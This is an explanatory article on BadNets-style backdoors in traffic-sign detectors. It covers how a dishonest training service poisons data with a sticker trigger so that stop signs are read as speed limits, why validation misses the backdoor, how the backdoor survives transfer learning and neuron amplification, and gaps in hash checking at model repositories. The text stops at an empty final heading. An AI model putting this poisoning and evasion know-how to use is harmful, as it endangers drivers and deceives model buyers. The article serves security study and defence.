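# Backdoored traffic-sign recognition: when the service that trains a car's sign detector hides a trigger in it

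## A car camera, a training service and a hidden trigger

Traffic-sign recognition finds road signs in a vehicle's camera images and reads them. Its output may appear as a speed-limit symbol on the driver's display or go to software that controls the car. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that at least thirteen sell cars with a windshield camera that reads signs.

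Traffic-sign detectors rely increasingly on neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples instead of following written rules. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so many companies pay an outside service to do it. A dishonest service could return a network with a backdoor. The network would read signs about as well as a normal one, but it would report a stop sign as a speed limit if the sign carried a mark the service had chosen, such as a yellow square.

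Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), at New York University, described this scenario in *BadNets* and built working examples. They called the resulting model a BadNet. The more general term is a backdoored model, and the mark that switches on the hidden behaviour is the trigger. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) credits them with the first backdoor of this kind.

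### From camera frame to sign label

The 2017 experiments used Faster R-CNN, a detector that Ren, He and colleagues introduced in 2015. It works in two stages on top of a shared set of layers.

The detector receives each frame as a grid of pixel values. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, turn the grid into a coarser map of features, with edges and patches of colour in the early layers and more complex shapes in the later ones. A small network then slides over this map. At each position, it gives each of nine reference boxes (three sizes, each in three proportions) an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain some kind of object rather than background. It also shifts and stretches the boxes to fit. A frame of 1000 by 600 pixels produces about 20,000 boxes. The detector removes near-duplicates and keeps the highest-scoring boxes, typically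 300 at most, for a closer look.

For each of those regions, the final layers compute a probability for every possible label. The labels in the 2017 system were stop sign, speed-limit sign, warning sign and no sign. The detector chooses the label with the highest probability and reports that probability as its confidence. For a stop sign at the roadside, it might output a box, the label "stop" and a confidence of 97 percent. In the simplest arrangement, the warning or driving function uses only that label and doesn't check the image again, so it acts on the label even when it is wrong.

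Ren and colleagues measured Faster R-CNN at 5 frames per second with a large set of shared layers and 17 with a smaller one. One-stage detectors such as YOLO run faster because they skip the separate proposal step. Faster R-CNN remains in use, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists it as a leading choice where accuracy matters, including in autonomous driving. The choice of detector probably matters little for a backdoor, because both designs compute the label from the network's weights, which the outside service supplies.

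### What the user sends and what comes back

An engineer decides on a network's architecture in advance: how many layers, how large, in what order. The weights are the numbers by which each layer multiplies its input, often millions of them, and training exists to find good values for them. The training set pairs images $x_i$ with correct labels $z_i$. For each image the training program compares the network's output with the label by means of a loss function, a number that grows with the mismatch, and then adjusts the weights slightly so that the loss falls. Writing $F_\Theta$ for the network with weights $\Theta$, the aim is

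$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i),$$

that is, the weights with the smallest total mismatch over the training set. In practice training only gets near this. A detector's loss also has a term for how well the boxes fit, but the principle is the same.

The loss depends on whether the output matches the label, not on which part of the image produced the match. If many training images show a stop sign with a yellow square and are labelled "speed limit", weights that tie the yellow square to "speed limit" reduce the loss, just as weights that tie a red octagon to "stop" do. Adding altered or mislabelled examples like these is called poisoning, and it was the main method Gu and colleagues used.

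Their threat model, the statement of who can do what, has two parties. The *user* wants a working detector. The *trainer* is the outside party. The user sends a description of the architecture $F$ together with the training data, and the trainer sends back weights $\Theta'$. Since the user does not fully trust the trainer, she keeps back a validation set $D_{valid}$ of labelled images that the trainer never sees, runs the delivered network on it, and accepts only if the accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ reaches a threshold:

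$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \ge a^*.$$

The user might take the threshold $a^*$ from her knowledge of the task, from a simpler model she trained herself, or from her contract with the trainer. How often carmakers buy training this way is a separate question.

The trainer can poison the data, change settings such as the learning rate, or even write weights by hand. He cannot change the architecture, because the user specified it and would notice. Later work often assumes a less powerful attacker. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats outsourced training as a standard setting for backdoor attacks, but its attacker only marks and relabels a controlled share of the training images and leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

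A dishonest trainer looks for weights $\Theta^{adv}$ that meet two conditions. The accuracy condition is that the network passes the user's test:

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \ge a^*.$$

For the trigger condition, let $\mathcal{P}(x)$ equal 1 if image $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and let $l(x)$ be the label the attacker wants. Then, for every $x$ with $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$,

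$$l(x) = \arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) \quad \text{and} \quad l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x).$$

This means that whenever the trigger is present, the network gives the highest probability to the attacker's label, which differs from the one an honestly trained network would choose. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong label. If the attack makes the network read stop signs as speed-limit signs, $l(x)$ is always "speed limit", and $\mathcal{P}$ must mean "a stop sign with the mark on it". An honestly trained network would also label a marked speed-limit sign "speed limit", so including those signs would make the inequality fail. Gu and colleagues call an attack untargeted when the attacker only wants confusion and accepts any wrong label. Their road-sign version, a random-target attack, draws the wrong label at random.

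No real network meets a condition that begins with "for every $x$", so experimenters measure how often the condition holds. *Clean accuracy* is the share of images without a trigger that the model labels correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of images with the trigger that receive the attacker's label, or any wrong label if the attacker chose none. For handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues instead report the *error* on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, so a low error means the attack worked.

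### Why both conditions can hold at once

A network trained to make a gross mistake need not be worse at its job. Gu and colleagues explain why by picturing two networks side by side. One is an ordinary classifier, and the other only checks for the trigger. A merging layer takes both outputs and passes on the ordinary label unless the second network has detected the trigger, in which case it outputs the attacker's label. Adding the trigger check doesn't make the ordinary classifier any worse, because the attacker's label is used only on images that contain the trigger.

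The trainer cannot deliver that arrangement, since the extra network and the merging layer would change the architecture. He can instead look for weights that make the user's own architecture behave as if the extra parts were there. Whether such weights exist is an empirical question. The 2017 team first tested it on handwritten digits, with a bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the corner as the trigger. The honest network had an error of 0.5 percent. The team trained a separate backdoored network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The expanded 2019 version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, reports that these networks had errors between 0.45 and 0.67 percent on clean digits and missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09 percent of triggered digits.

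Another version of the digit attack fits the two-network picture more closely. The trigger was meant to make the network report each digit as the next one up, so a 3 would become a 4. To do that, the network must still recognise the digit, so the trigger recogniser has to work with the ordinary classifier rather than override it. The average error was 0.48 percent on clean digits and 0.56 percent on triggered ones.

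The team found filters in the first layer of the digit networks that seemed to respond only to the trigger. The sign detector had no such filters, perhaps because signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles. But its last convolutional layer had groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image. This is roughly what one would expect if training had merged the sign detector and the separate trigger recogniser into a single set of weights.

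The two conditions conflict slightly. As the share of triggered digits in the training set rose, the error on triggered digits fell and the error on clean digits rose. But a share of 10 percent was enough for the attack to succeed, and it lowered accuracy on clean digits only slightly. Digits are easy to recognize, so the result may not carry over to road signs, though in the sign experiments the detector also classified more than nine in ten stop signs with stickers as speed limits.

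### Why the user's test misses it

The validation set measures accuracy on the images that happen to be in it. Suppose a share $q$ of them contain the trigger. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-q)\times(\text{clean accuracy}) + q\times(\text{accuracy on triggered images}).$$

If $q$ is zero, the last term vanishes, and two networks with the same clean accuracy get the same score no matter what they do when the trigger appears. A network that fails on every marked stop sign can then fully meet the accuracy condition.

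A few accidental triggers in the validation set would hardly help the user find the backdoor. If one stop sign in a set of 1,000 images happens to have a yellow note on it, a backdoor that works perfectly lowers the network's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. At an accuracy of about 90 percent, chance variation in a test of that size is around one percentage point, so the user would not notice the drop. Collecting 100,000 images of the same kind would reduce the chance variation, but the hundred misreadings caused by the backdoor would be mixed in with some ten thousand ordinary mistakes, and the user would have no particular reason to look at them together. The team had checked that the corner with the trigger was always dark in normal digit images, so those images could not produce even this small drop.

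The user needs images with the trigger on them to measure the trigger condition directly, but only the trainer knows what the trigger looks like. She could put her own stickers on test images, but that would reveal a backdoor only if one of them were close enough to the real trigger, which could be something as arbitrary as a flower.

### Adversarial examples and cruder poisoning

Research on adversarial examples also uses stickers on stop signs, so these attacks are easily confused with backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to fool an honestly trained model. The attacker searches for a pattern that exploits mistakes the model already makes, and has to use whatever pattern the search finds. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the mark first and then trains the network to respond to it, so the mark can look like ordinary litter.

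Wang and colleagues tested published adversarial attacks on four commercial vehicle models, using stickers meant to stop a camera from detecting a sign at all. They generated the stickers using publicly available detectors because the vehicles' own software is closed. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source model and vehicle, 28 had no effect. A dishonest trainer would not need a substitute detector, because he trained the network in the car. The comparison is limited, however, because the vehicle tests did not include backdoors, and a backdoor would still have to work despite whatever else the vehicle does with the label.

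Hardening a network against adversarial examples may not remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are like bugs, whereas a backdoor uses a neural network as intended, to recognise some property of an image and treat such images specially. NIST notes, however, that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later inputs. Here, that means corrupting the detector's training and putting the mark on the sign.

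Other forms of poisoning simply make a model perform badly. NIST calls this availability poisoning and says that ordinary performance figures usually expose it. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) slightly changed the pixels of every image in a German road-sign training set and trained a classifier on the result. Its accuracy on clean images was 10.6 percent, against 99.90 percent without the attack. A user with any sensible $a^*$ would reject that model, because the validation set contains the same kind of image that the model gets wrong.

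### Buying the training or downloading the model

In the arrangement described so far, the trainer does all the training and the user installs the finished model. Gu and colleagues call this full outsourcing. A user may instead use transfer learning, in which she downloads a trained model, keeps its early layers, and retrains the rest on her own images for a related task. This saves a great deal of computing. The person who uploaded the model may never know who the user is or what she wants it for.

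The attacker has less control in that case because the user retrains the model on clean data after he delivers it. He needs a network that scores well on its original task, still scores well after retraining for the new one, and still misclassifies signs when the trigger appears. Full outsourcing is the special case in which the task stays the same and the user retrains nothing. The 2017 team tested the harder case by retraining a backdoored detector of American signs to recognize Swedish ones, and part of the backdoor's effect survived.

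*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* describes another way for a backdoor to get into a network. The user downloads a poisoned dataset, does all the training herself, and builds in the backdoor without knowing it.

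## The 2017 experiment with a yellow square, a bomb and a flower

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, because a simple task let them compare several versions of the attack and look inside the network. They picked a share of the training images at random, added copies with the trigger and a false label, and trained the network again on the enlarged set. Some versions did not train properly until the team changed settings such as the step size, which a dishonest trainer is free to do.

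The attack is harder on road signs than on images of digits. In a digit image, the trigger always occupies the same pixels at the same brightness. A sticker on a sign appears larger as the car approaches, and its apparent shape and colour vary with the angle and the light. The detector also has to find the sign in a larger scene before it can misclassify it.

### The signs, the stickers and the six networks

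The team trained a Faster R-CNN detector on 8,612 photographs of American roads, each with a labelled box around every sign. The photographs come from a collection that *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2014) describes as the largest public collection of American signs. The collection distinguishes dozens of sign types, but the detector had to tell apart only stop, speed-limit and warning signs, so a 25 mph sign and a 65 mph sign belonged to the same class. When the backdoored detector labels a stop sign as a speed limit, it doesn't give a number, so the experiment doesn't show what speed a car would have displayed.

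The three triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and sat near the bottom of the sign. All the stickers were digital, except in one photograph. The team used the labelled box in each image to find the sign and scale the sticker to it. The box doesn't record the sign's angle, so a digital sticker always faced the camera, even on a sign photographed from the side. A paper sticker on that sign would have looked narrower, as the sign itself did.

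Many of the stickers must have been tiny in the images. The original collection's home page, UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, gives sign sizes from 6 by 6 to 167 by 168 pixels. A common American stop sign is about 30 inches across and a Post-it note about 3, so on a sign 30 pixels wide the note would cover roughly three pixels by three, which is too small for a flower to look much like one. For distant signs, the network probably learned to respond to a small patch of unusual colour, whichever sticker was used.

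Greyscale images are another reason to doubt the digital tests. Møgelmose and colleagues could use only 3,156 of the 7,855 labelled signs in the original collection for a detector that needed colour, because the rest were in greyscale. The 2017 study does not explain how the team handled these images. If the team pasted yellow squares onto them, each square would have been the only colour in its image, and far easier to learn than a yellow note on a real street.

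The team built six backdoored networks, two for each trigger. One was for the targeted attack, from stop sign to speed limit, and the other was for the random-target attack on signs of every class. In the short workshop version of the study, Gu and colleagues describe putting the yellow square on every stop-sign image in the training set. A trainer with full control has no reason to mark fewer. But because of this, the sign results, unlike the digit results, don't show how few marked images would have been enough.

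The team trained only one network for each combination, so the study also can't show how much the results would vary if it trained them again. Later collections are much larger. For example, NIST's *image classification aug2020* (2020) contains 1,104 sign classifiers, half of them with a hidden trigger. For the 2017 networks, the only check on how much retraining changes the results comes from the code that the team released afterwards.

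### What the targeted networks did

The table gives Gu and colleagues' results for the targeted attack, in percent. The expanded 2019 version of their paper has the same figures. "Marked" means that the image carries that network's own trigger.

| | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs read correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs read correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
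| Clean warning signs read correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average clean accuracy, as printed | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Marked stop signs read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Out of 1,000 unmarked stop signs, the yellow-square network would classify 878 correctly. That is 19 fewer than the model trained without the backdoor, too small a drop to make a user suspicious. With a yellow square on each sign, the network would classify 903 of them as speed limits. The study does not break down the other 97, which the network may have classified correctly, mistaken for warning signs or failed to detect. The attack is far less dependable than it was on digits, where the trigger failed on fewer than one image in a thousand, but a 90% success rate is still enough for an attacker who wants one car to run one stop sign.

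The table lacks the honest model's result on the same marked signs, which belongs in the bottom left cell. A sticker covers part of a sign, and perhaps any detector would sometimes mistake a partly covered stop sign for something else. Without that result, a reader of the 2017 paper can't tell how much of the 90.3 percent came from the backdoor.

In the notes to their code release, Gu and colleagues report a new run of the targeted attack. The backdoored networks classified 90.9 percent (yellow square), 91.9 percent (bomb) and 92.1 percent (flower) of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The honest model did so for fewer than 1.5 percent, so the sticker alone explains almost none of the effect.

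The fresh run also removes most of the differences between the triggers. In the paper, the yellow square trailed the bomb by almost four points, but in the code release the gap is one point. The choice of mark, whether a plain patch or a distinctive picture, seems to matter little, at least among these three, so guessing what the mark looks like is probably a poor way to find a backdoor.

### Would the user's test have caught them?

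Gu and colleagues first wrote that validation alone was not enough to detect the attack on the digit networks. In the 2019 version, they wrote more strongly that validation testing cannot detect it. In both versions, they claimed more narrowly that the sign networks would pass validation because their average accuracy stayed close to the honest model's.

Whether the backdoored networks pass the user's test depends on her accuracy threshold. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 points for the yellow square and 2.9 for the bomb, and rose by 0.2 for the flower. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) repeated one of the sign attacks with 6,889 training images and 1,724 test images. On a test of that size, chance alone moves an accuracy of 90 percent by about 0.7 points. A threshold of 85 percent would accept all three networks, while 88 would reject the bomb network. But the user has no particular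 reason to choose 88 unless she knows that an honest trainer could have reached 90, and she hired the trainer because she couldn't easily find that out herself.

The average also hides something. The printed averages are not plain means of the three classes. For the bomb network, the plain mean of 88.4, 76.3 and 91.4 is 85.4, while the paper gives 87.1. The team seems to have averaged over signs, so that a common class counts for more. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015), in *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs*, list how many signs of each type the collection holds. Adding the original set to the training part of its later extension gives 4,546 warning signs, 3,002 stop signs and 2,260 speed-limit signs, or about 46, 31 and 23 percent. With those weights,

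$$\text{average} \approx 0.46\,A_{\text{warning}} + 0.31\,A_{\text{stop}} + 0.23\,A_{\text{speed}},$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy on one class, and the formula reproduces all four printed averages to within about 0.1 points. The exact mix in the team's own test set remains unknown, but it can't have been very different.

Speed-limit signs therefore make up less than a quarter of the score. The bomb network classified 76.3 percent of them correctly, compared with 88.3 percent for the honest model. This 12-point drop lowers the average by only about 2.8 points, but a user who checked each class separately would see the full drop. If she required 80 percent in every class, she would reject the bomb network and accept the other two backdoored networks, which scored 82.9 and 84.7 percent on speed-limit signs.

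The claim that validation cannot catch the attack therefore looks too strong, at least for one of the three networks, but that depends on whether the 12-point drop is real. A test set of 1,724 images would hold roughly 400 images of speed-limit signs, of which the honest model would get about 47 wrong and the bomb network about 95. That difference is too large for chance if the 400 images are independent. They probably aren't, because the images come from video and the same sign can appear in several frames, so 400 images may show far fewer than 400 signs.

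Speed-limit signs are also the class most likely to give unstable results. American ones are white rectangles with little colour or shape to set them apart. In a 2014 test by Møgelmose and colleagues, an older type of detector found 93.6 percent of stop signs but only 47.7 percent of speed-limit signs. Faster R-CNN performs much better, but small differences between training runs may still affect the hardest class most.

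The figures in Gu and colleagues' code release support this suspicion. There, the bomb network scores 84.1 percent on clean speed-limit signs, 7.8 points more than in the paper, while the honest model drops from 88.3 to 83.3. The bomb network now beats the honest one on the class where it had looked so weak. According to the release notes, the implementation and the split between training and test images differ slightly from the original, "but the results are pretty close". Most of them are, but the bomb network's result on clean speed-limit signs clearly is not.

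The bomb network probably did score 76.3 in the original run, because that figure fits its printed average of 87.1. If 76.3 were a misprint for 84.1, the average would be near 88.9. It is more likely that the drop came from that particular run or split and had little to do with the backdoor.

A per-class check would then have caught the bomb network in 2017 more or less by luck. In the second run, the bomb and flower networks meet any threshold for speed-limit signs that the honest model meets. The yellow-square network scored 82.1, so only a threshold between 82.1 and 83.3 would have separated it from the honest one. A user should still check each class, since it takes no extra effort and may reveal a clumsy attack, but she shouldn't take a clean result as evidence that the network is honest.

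The second run is also relevant to the team's claim that the yellow square lowers clean accuracy by less than 1 percent. In the paper the drop is 0.7 points. In the code release the yellow-square network does worse than the honest model on every class, by 2.3 points on stop signs, 1.2 on speed-limit signs and 1.3 on warning signs, so the average drop is between 1.2 and 2.3 points however the classes are weighted. The claim understates the drop a little, but this makes no practical difference to a user who doesn't know the honest model's score.

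### When any wrong label will do

For the random-target attack, the 2017 paper gives results only for the yellow square. This table also includes the honest model's results on marked signs. All figures are again percentages of signs read correctly.

| | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Average, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model, clean signs | 87.8 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Honest model, marked signs | 81.3 | 72.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 |
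| Backdoored model, clean signs | 87.8 | 83.2 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
| Backdoored model, marked signs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The first cell is probably an error. The same model without a backdoor scores 89.7 on clean stop signs in the other table, and only 89.7 fits the printed average of 90.0.

Adding a yellow square to the signs lowers the average accuracy of the model without the backdoor from 90.0 to 82.0 percent. Its accuracy on speed-limit signs drops by almost 16 points, perhaps because a white rectangle has so few other distinguishing features. The backdoored network correctly identifies only 1.3 percent of signs marked in the same way.

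The honest model's failures also seem to be of a different kind. It fails on nearly 19 percent of marked stop signs, but in the code release it classifies fewer than 1.5 percent of them as speed limits. If the two runs are comparable, most of its failures must be signs that it missed or classified as warnings. Missing a stop sign is dangerous too, but the honest model has no special tendency to classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit.

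Gu and colleagues interpret the 1.3 percent to mean that the network assigned more than 98 percent of marked signs to one of the other two classes. The table gives only the share of correct labels, so some of the remainder could be missed signs. In their repeat of this attack, Liu and colleagues added a marked copy of every training image and got a clean accuracy of 85 percent and a success rate of 99.2 percent. They define success as the fraction of clean accuracy that the trigger destroys:

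$$\text{success} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{marked}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

By that definition, the 2017 network scores $1 - 1.3/86.4$, or 98.5 percent. This is close to the 2018 result, which is not an independent replication because two of the three 2018 authors had also worked on the original.

The random-target attack lowered average clean accuracy by 3.6 points, more than any of the targeted ones, which may be because it is harder to learn. If marked stop signs are labelled "speed limit" half the time and "warning" the other half, a network can learn that "stop" is wrong but not which of the other two labels to give. The loss is then lowest when the network divides its probability about evenly between them. If that happened here, its confidence in either label would have been near 50 percent, and a car that ignored uncertain readings would have discarded many of them but still missed the stop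 sign. This is a guess from the way such training works, since the paper gives no confidence figures for this attack.

The targeted attack doesn't have this weakness because its false label is always the same, so the network can learn to predict it with high confidence. The team's one physical test shows this.

### A real stop sign

The team stuck a standard yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, made sure no cars were in the area, photographed the sign and removed the note. The backdoored network labelled the stop sign in the picture as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. In the 2019 version, Gu and colleagues call this the first real-world demonstration of a backdoor attack on traffic-sign detection.

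The photograph does resolve one of the doubts about the digital stickers. The network had trained on flat coloured squares that a program had pasted into images, always facing the camera. A paper note has shadows and texture, and its colour depends on the daylight, but the backdoor still worked. The location was also different. The training images came from Southern California, where the weather was mostly sunny, as Møgelmose and colleagues warn other researchers, while the 2017 team worked in Brooklyn. So the backdoor did not depend on the exact pixels of the training stickers or on Californian streets.

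The team write that they took the picture to verify that their networks *reliably* misread stop signs, but one picture can't show reliability. A single success could come from a trigger that works on real signs 95 times in 100 or only 30. The 95 percent confidence is the probability that the network assigned to its classification of this image, not the share of real stop signs on which the note would work. The paper also doesn't report how the network classified the same sign without the note, or how the honest model classified it with the note. Given the control in the code release, the honest model very probably would not have classified it as a speed limit.

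A car's camera also records a sign many times as the car approaches. When Møgelmose and colleagues tested a tracking program on driving video, the 77 physical stop signs in it produced 682 separate detections, about nine for each sign. The program reported a sign only after detecting it in three frames in a row, and treated anything shorter as a false alarm. Such a filter might block a backdoor that worked only intermittently, but one that worked in nearly every frame would pass easily and give the driver a steady wrong reading. If the trigger worked 90 percent of the time, about eight of the nine detections would be wrong on average, but its failures could cluster over a whole stretch of road because distance, glare and angle change gradually. A still photograph captures only one distance, angle and lighting condition, so it can't show whether a trigger would keep working as a car approaches,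 and later researchers had to test printed triggers with moving cameras.

### The neurons that responded to the trigger

The team averaged the activity of each neuron in the random-target network's last convolutional layer, once over clean images and once over marked ones. Subtracting one average from the other revealed three distinct groups of neurons that respond to the trigger.

Gu and colleagues write that these neurons are active if and only if the trigger is present, and that the trigger leaves all the others unaffected. Averages can't fully establish this, because a neuron that responded to one clean image in a hundred would look almost inactive in the average. In the workshop version, they more cautiously call the other neurons "largely unaffected".

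The comparison also doesn't prove that the three groups of neurons cause the misreading, since they might only accompany it. Testing this requires changing the neurons and seeing whether the labels change. The team did so by amplifying them before retraining the detector on Swedish signs, and Liu and colleagues did so by pruning inactive neurons from the same layer.

The user can look for silent neurons without knowing the trigger, by running her clean images through the network and recording which neurons stay inactive. The 2017 paper suggests inspecting any part of a network that validation never activates, but says detection would probably be difficult because trained networks are so hard to explain. Some neurons in a network without a backdoor also do very little, so a silent neuron is not proof of a backdoor. A trainer who knows about the check can also try to make the trigger use the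 same neurons as ordinary signs.

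## A downloaded American sign model retrained for Swedish signs

To test whether a backdoor survives transfer learning, Gu and colleagues imagined an attacker who uploads a backdoored detector of American signs to a public repository. A user downloads it and retrains part of it on clean images of Swedish signs, which the attacker never sees.

Faster R-CNN ends in three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. The user discards the weights of these three layers and keeps the convolutional layers. The convolutional layers detect edges, colours and simple shapes, which are useful for recognising signs in any country, so she has little reason to retrain them. The Swedish collection has five classes of sign (information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other) and the American one had three, so she widens the last layer and then trains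 all three fully connected layers from scratch. Gu and colleagues chose this method because it was common. Several popular tutorials recommended it, and other researchers had recently used it for traffic signs.

### Why the trigger detector survives

The neurons that respond to the trigger are in the last convolutional layer, which the user keeps unchanged, so a sticker on a Swedish sign activates them just as it did on an American one. The team confirmed this by comparing the layer's average activity on Swedish signs with and without the sticker.

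It is less obvious why these neurons still affect the label. No Swedish training image contains the trigger, so the new layers never learn to connect it with a wrong answer. But they never learn to disregard it either. Write $a_j$ for the activity of neuron $j$ in the last convolutional layer and $W_{ij}$ for the weight that links it to neuron $i$ in the first new layer. Training changes that weight in proportion to

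$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, a_j,$$

where $\delta_i$ measures how much the loss would change if neuron $i$ received slightly more input. If neuron $j$ is silent on every training image, then $a_j = 0$, the product is zero, and the weight stays at its random starting value. (Many training programs also shrink all weights a little at each step, which would weaken the effect.) When the trigger appears, the silent neurons become active and feed the new layers through weights that training never corrected. This explanation follows from the way training works, but the team did not test it directly.

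If this explanation is right, the disturbance doesn't push the network toward any particular label. In the fully outsourced attack, the trainer also controlled the later layers and could train them to output "speed limit" when the trigger appeared. The user has thrown those layers away, and her Swedish network has no label for speed limits. The attack can therefore make the network less accurate on marked signs, but it no longer forces a label the attacker chose. Gu and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the marked signs received. They also don't state which of their American networks they retrained, though the neurons they follow come from the random-target network, which never had a single chosen label.

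An attacker who wants a particular car to run a particular stop sign can't rely on an attack that might make the detector classify the sign as a warning sign, miss it or classify it correctly.

### How much of the effect was left

The team compared two Swedish networks, one retrained from the honest American network and the other from the backdoored one. The table gives the percentage of signs each classified correctly and the change in percentage points when the trigger is on the sign.

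| | Honest origin, clean | Honest origin, marked | Change | Backdoored origin, clean | Backdoored origin, marked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 68.1 | 50.8 | −17.3 | 63.5 | 40.9 | −22.6 |
| Mandatory | 55.3 | 50.5 | −4.8 | 69.0 | 46.7 | −22.3 |
| Other | 59.3 | 56.9 | −2.4 | 61.4 | 44.2 | −17.2 |
| Information | 69.5 | 71.9 | +2.4 | 74.0 | 62.4 | −11.6 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.4 | −4.3 | 85.8 | 77.5 | −8.3 |
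| Average, as printed | 72.7 | 70.2 | −2.5 | 74.9 | 61.6 | −13.3 |

Adding the trigger to Swedish signs lowers the retrained backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points. The clean network loses 2.5 points on the same signs, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 11. This effect is much smaller than on American signs, where the random-target network's accuracy fell from 86.4 percent to 1.3 percent. After retraining, the backdoored network still classifies more than six in ten marked signs correctly.

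The user's own test would give her no reason for suspicion. The backdoored network scores 2.2 points higher than the honest one on clean signs, so if she had tested both, she would have picked the backdoored one. The difference probably means little, since the team trained only one network of each kind and most of the gap comes from mandatory signs, where the honest network did unusually badly.

Gu and colleagues write that the honest network shows no similar drop on marked signs, which is true on average but not for warning signs. On those, the honest network loses 17.3 points and the backdoored one 22.6, so most of the loss seems to come from covering part of the sign. Mandatory signs give much clearer evidence that the backdoor survived, because the honest network loses 4.8 points on them and the backdoored one loses 22.3.

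### Where the 25 percent comes from

The abstract of *BadNets* gives a larger number. It puts the average drop in accuracy after retraining at 25 percent, and nothing in the table above produces that figure. It comes from a second version of the attack, in which the attacker amplifies the trigger neurons before uploading the network. The team tried several strengths, with these results on Swedish signs:

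| Amplification | Clean | Marked | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

The paper highlights strength 20, where it reports a drop of more than 25 percent on marked signs. The attacked network's own accuracy falls by only 23.2 points at that setting. The reported figure matches the gap in accuracy on marked signs between an honest network and the one with the amplified attack, $70.2 - 45.1 = 25.1$ points. By the same measure, the plain attack lowers accuracy by 8.6 points.

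The 2019 introduction makes this harder to see by giving the 25 percent figure first and then describing amplification as a further increase, as if the plain attack had already reached 25 percent.

The paper also seems to understate how much the attack lowers accuracy on clean signs. It reports a 3 percent drop at strength 20, but the accuracy there, 68.3 percent, is 4.4 points below the honest network's and 6.6 below the unamplified network's. It is 3 points below the accuracy at strength 10, but that network is amplified too.

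A user might notice a loss of that size more easily here than in the fully outsourced case, because retraining often takes only a few hours on a single graphics processor. She could download a second public network, retrain it on the same Swedish images and see which does better. At strength 20 the difference might pass for ordinary variation between models, but at strength 100 the backdoored network would trail by 13 points. She would probably drop it then, without learning why it was worse. She could also test the download on American signs before retraining it, but the team reports no American results for the amplified networks.

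Amplifying the trigger neurons lowered accuracy on clean signs at every step, by 15.5 points in all. These neurons therefore respond to something in ordinary images too, so the claim that they are active if and only if the trigger is present isn't strictly true. Amplification also roughly doubled the accuracy gap between clean and marked signs, which is decent evidence that the neurons help to cause the errors and don't merely accompany them.

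All of this assumes that the user freezes the convolutional layers. If she retrained those too, the trigger neurons would change, and researchers have tried such retraining as a remedy.

### The audit of two model repositories

The attack works only if someone downloads the attacker's network, so Gu and colleagues examined two places where people got trained models at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo and the Keras library.

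The Caffe Model Zoo was a wiki page that listed 44 models by the time of the 2019 version. A typical entry linked to a short text file with the model's name, a download address and a hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one weight in the file changes the hash. A user can check whether she has the right file by computing the hash of her download and comparing it with the published one.

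Of the 27 text files the team found through the wiki, 20 listed no hash. One well-known model, Network in Network, had a hash that didn't match the file. The team suspected that its author had updated the weights but forgotten to update the hash. None of the entry's 25 comments mentioned the mismatch, so apparently hardly anyone was checking. Caffe had a script that downloaded models and checked hashes correctly, but it failed on 22 of the 27.

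Keras automatically downloads the weights when a programmer requests one of its standard models. Its download function accepted a hash, but because of a bug it never compared that hash with the file. The team replaced a correct hash with zeros, and Keras still loaded the model. They reported the bug to the developers.

These gaps would have let an attacker replace an honest model with a backdoored one by breaking into the server that stored it or, where the connection was unencrypted, by altering the file on its way to the user. The audit found no backdoored models. The 2017 version also describes an easier attack, in which the attacker could edit the wiki to add his own model with a correct hash. Checking the hash would then confirm only that the attacker's file had arrived undamaged.

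### Signing and scanning in 2025 and 2026

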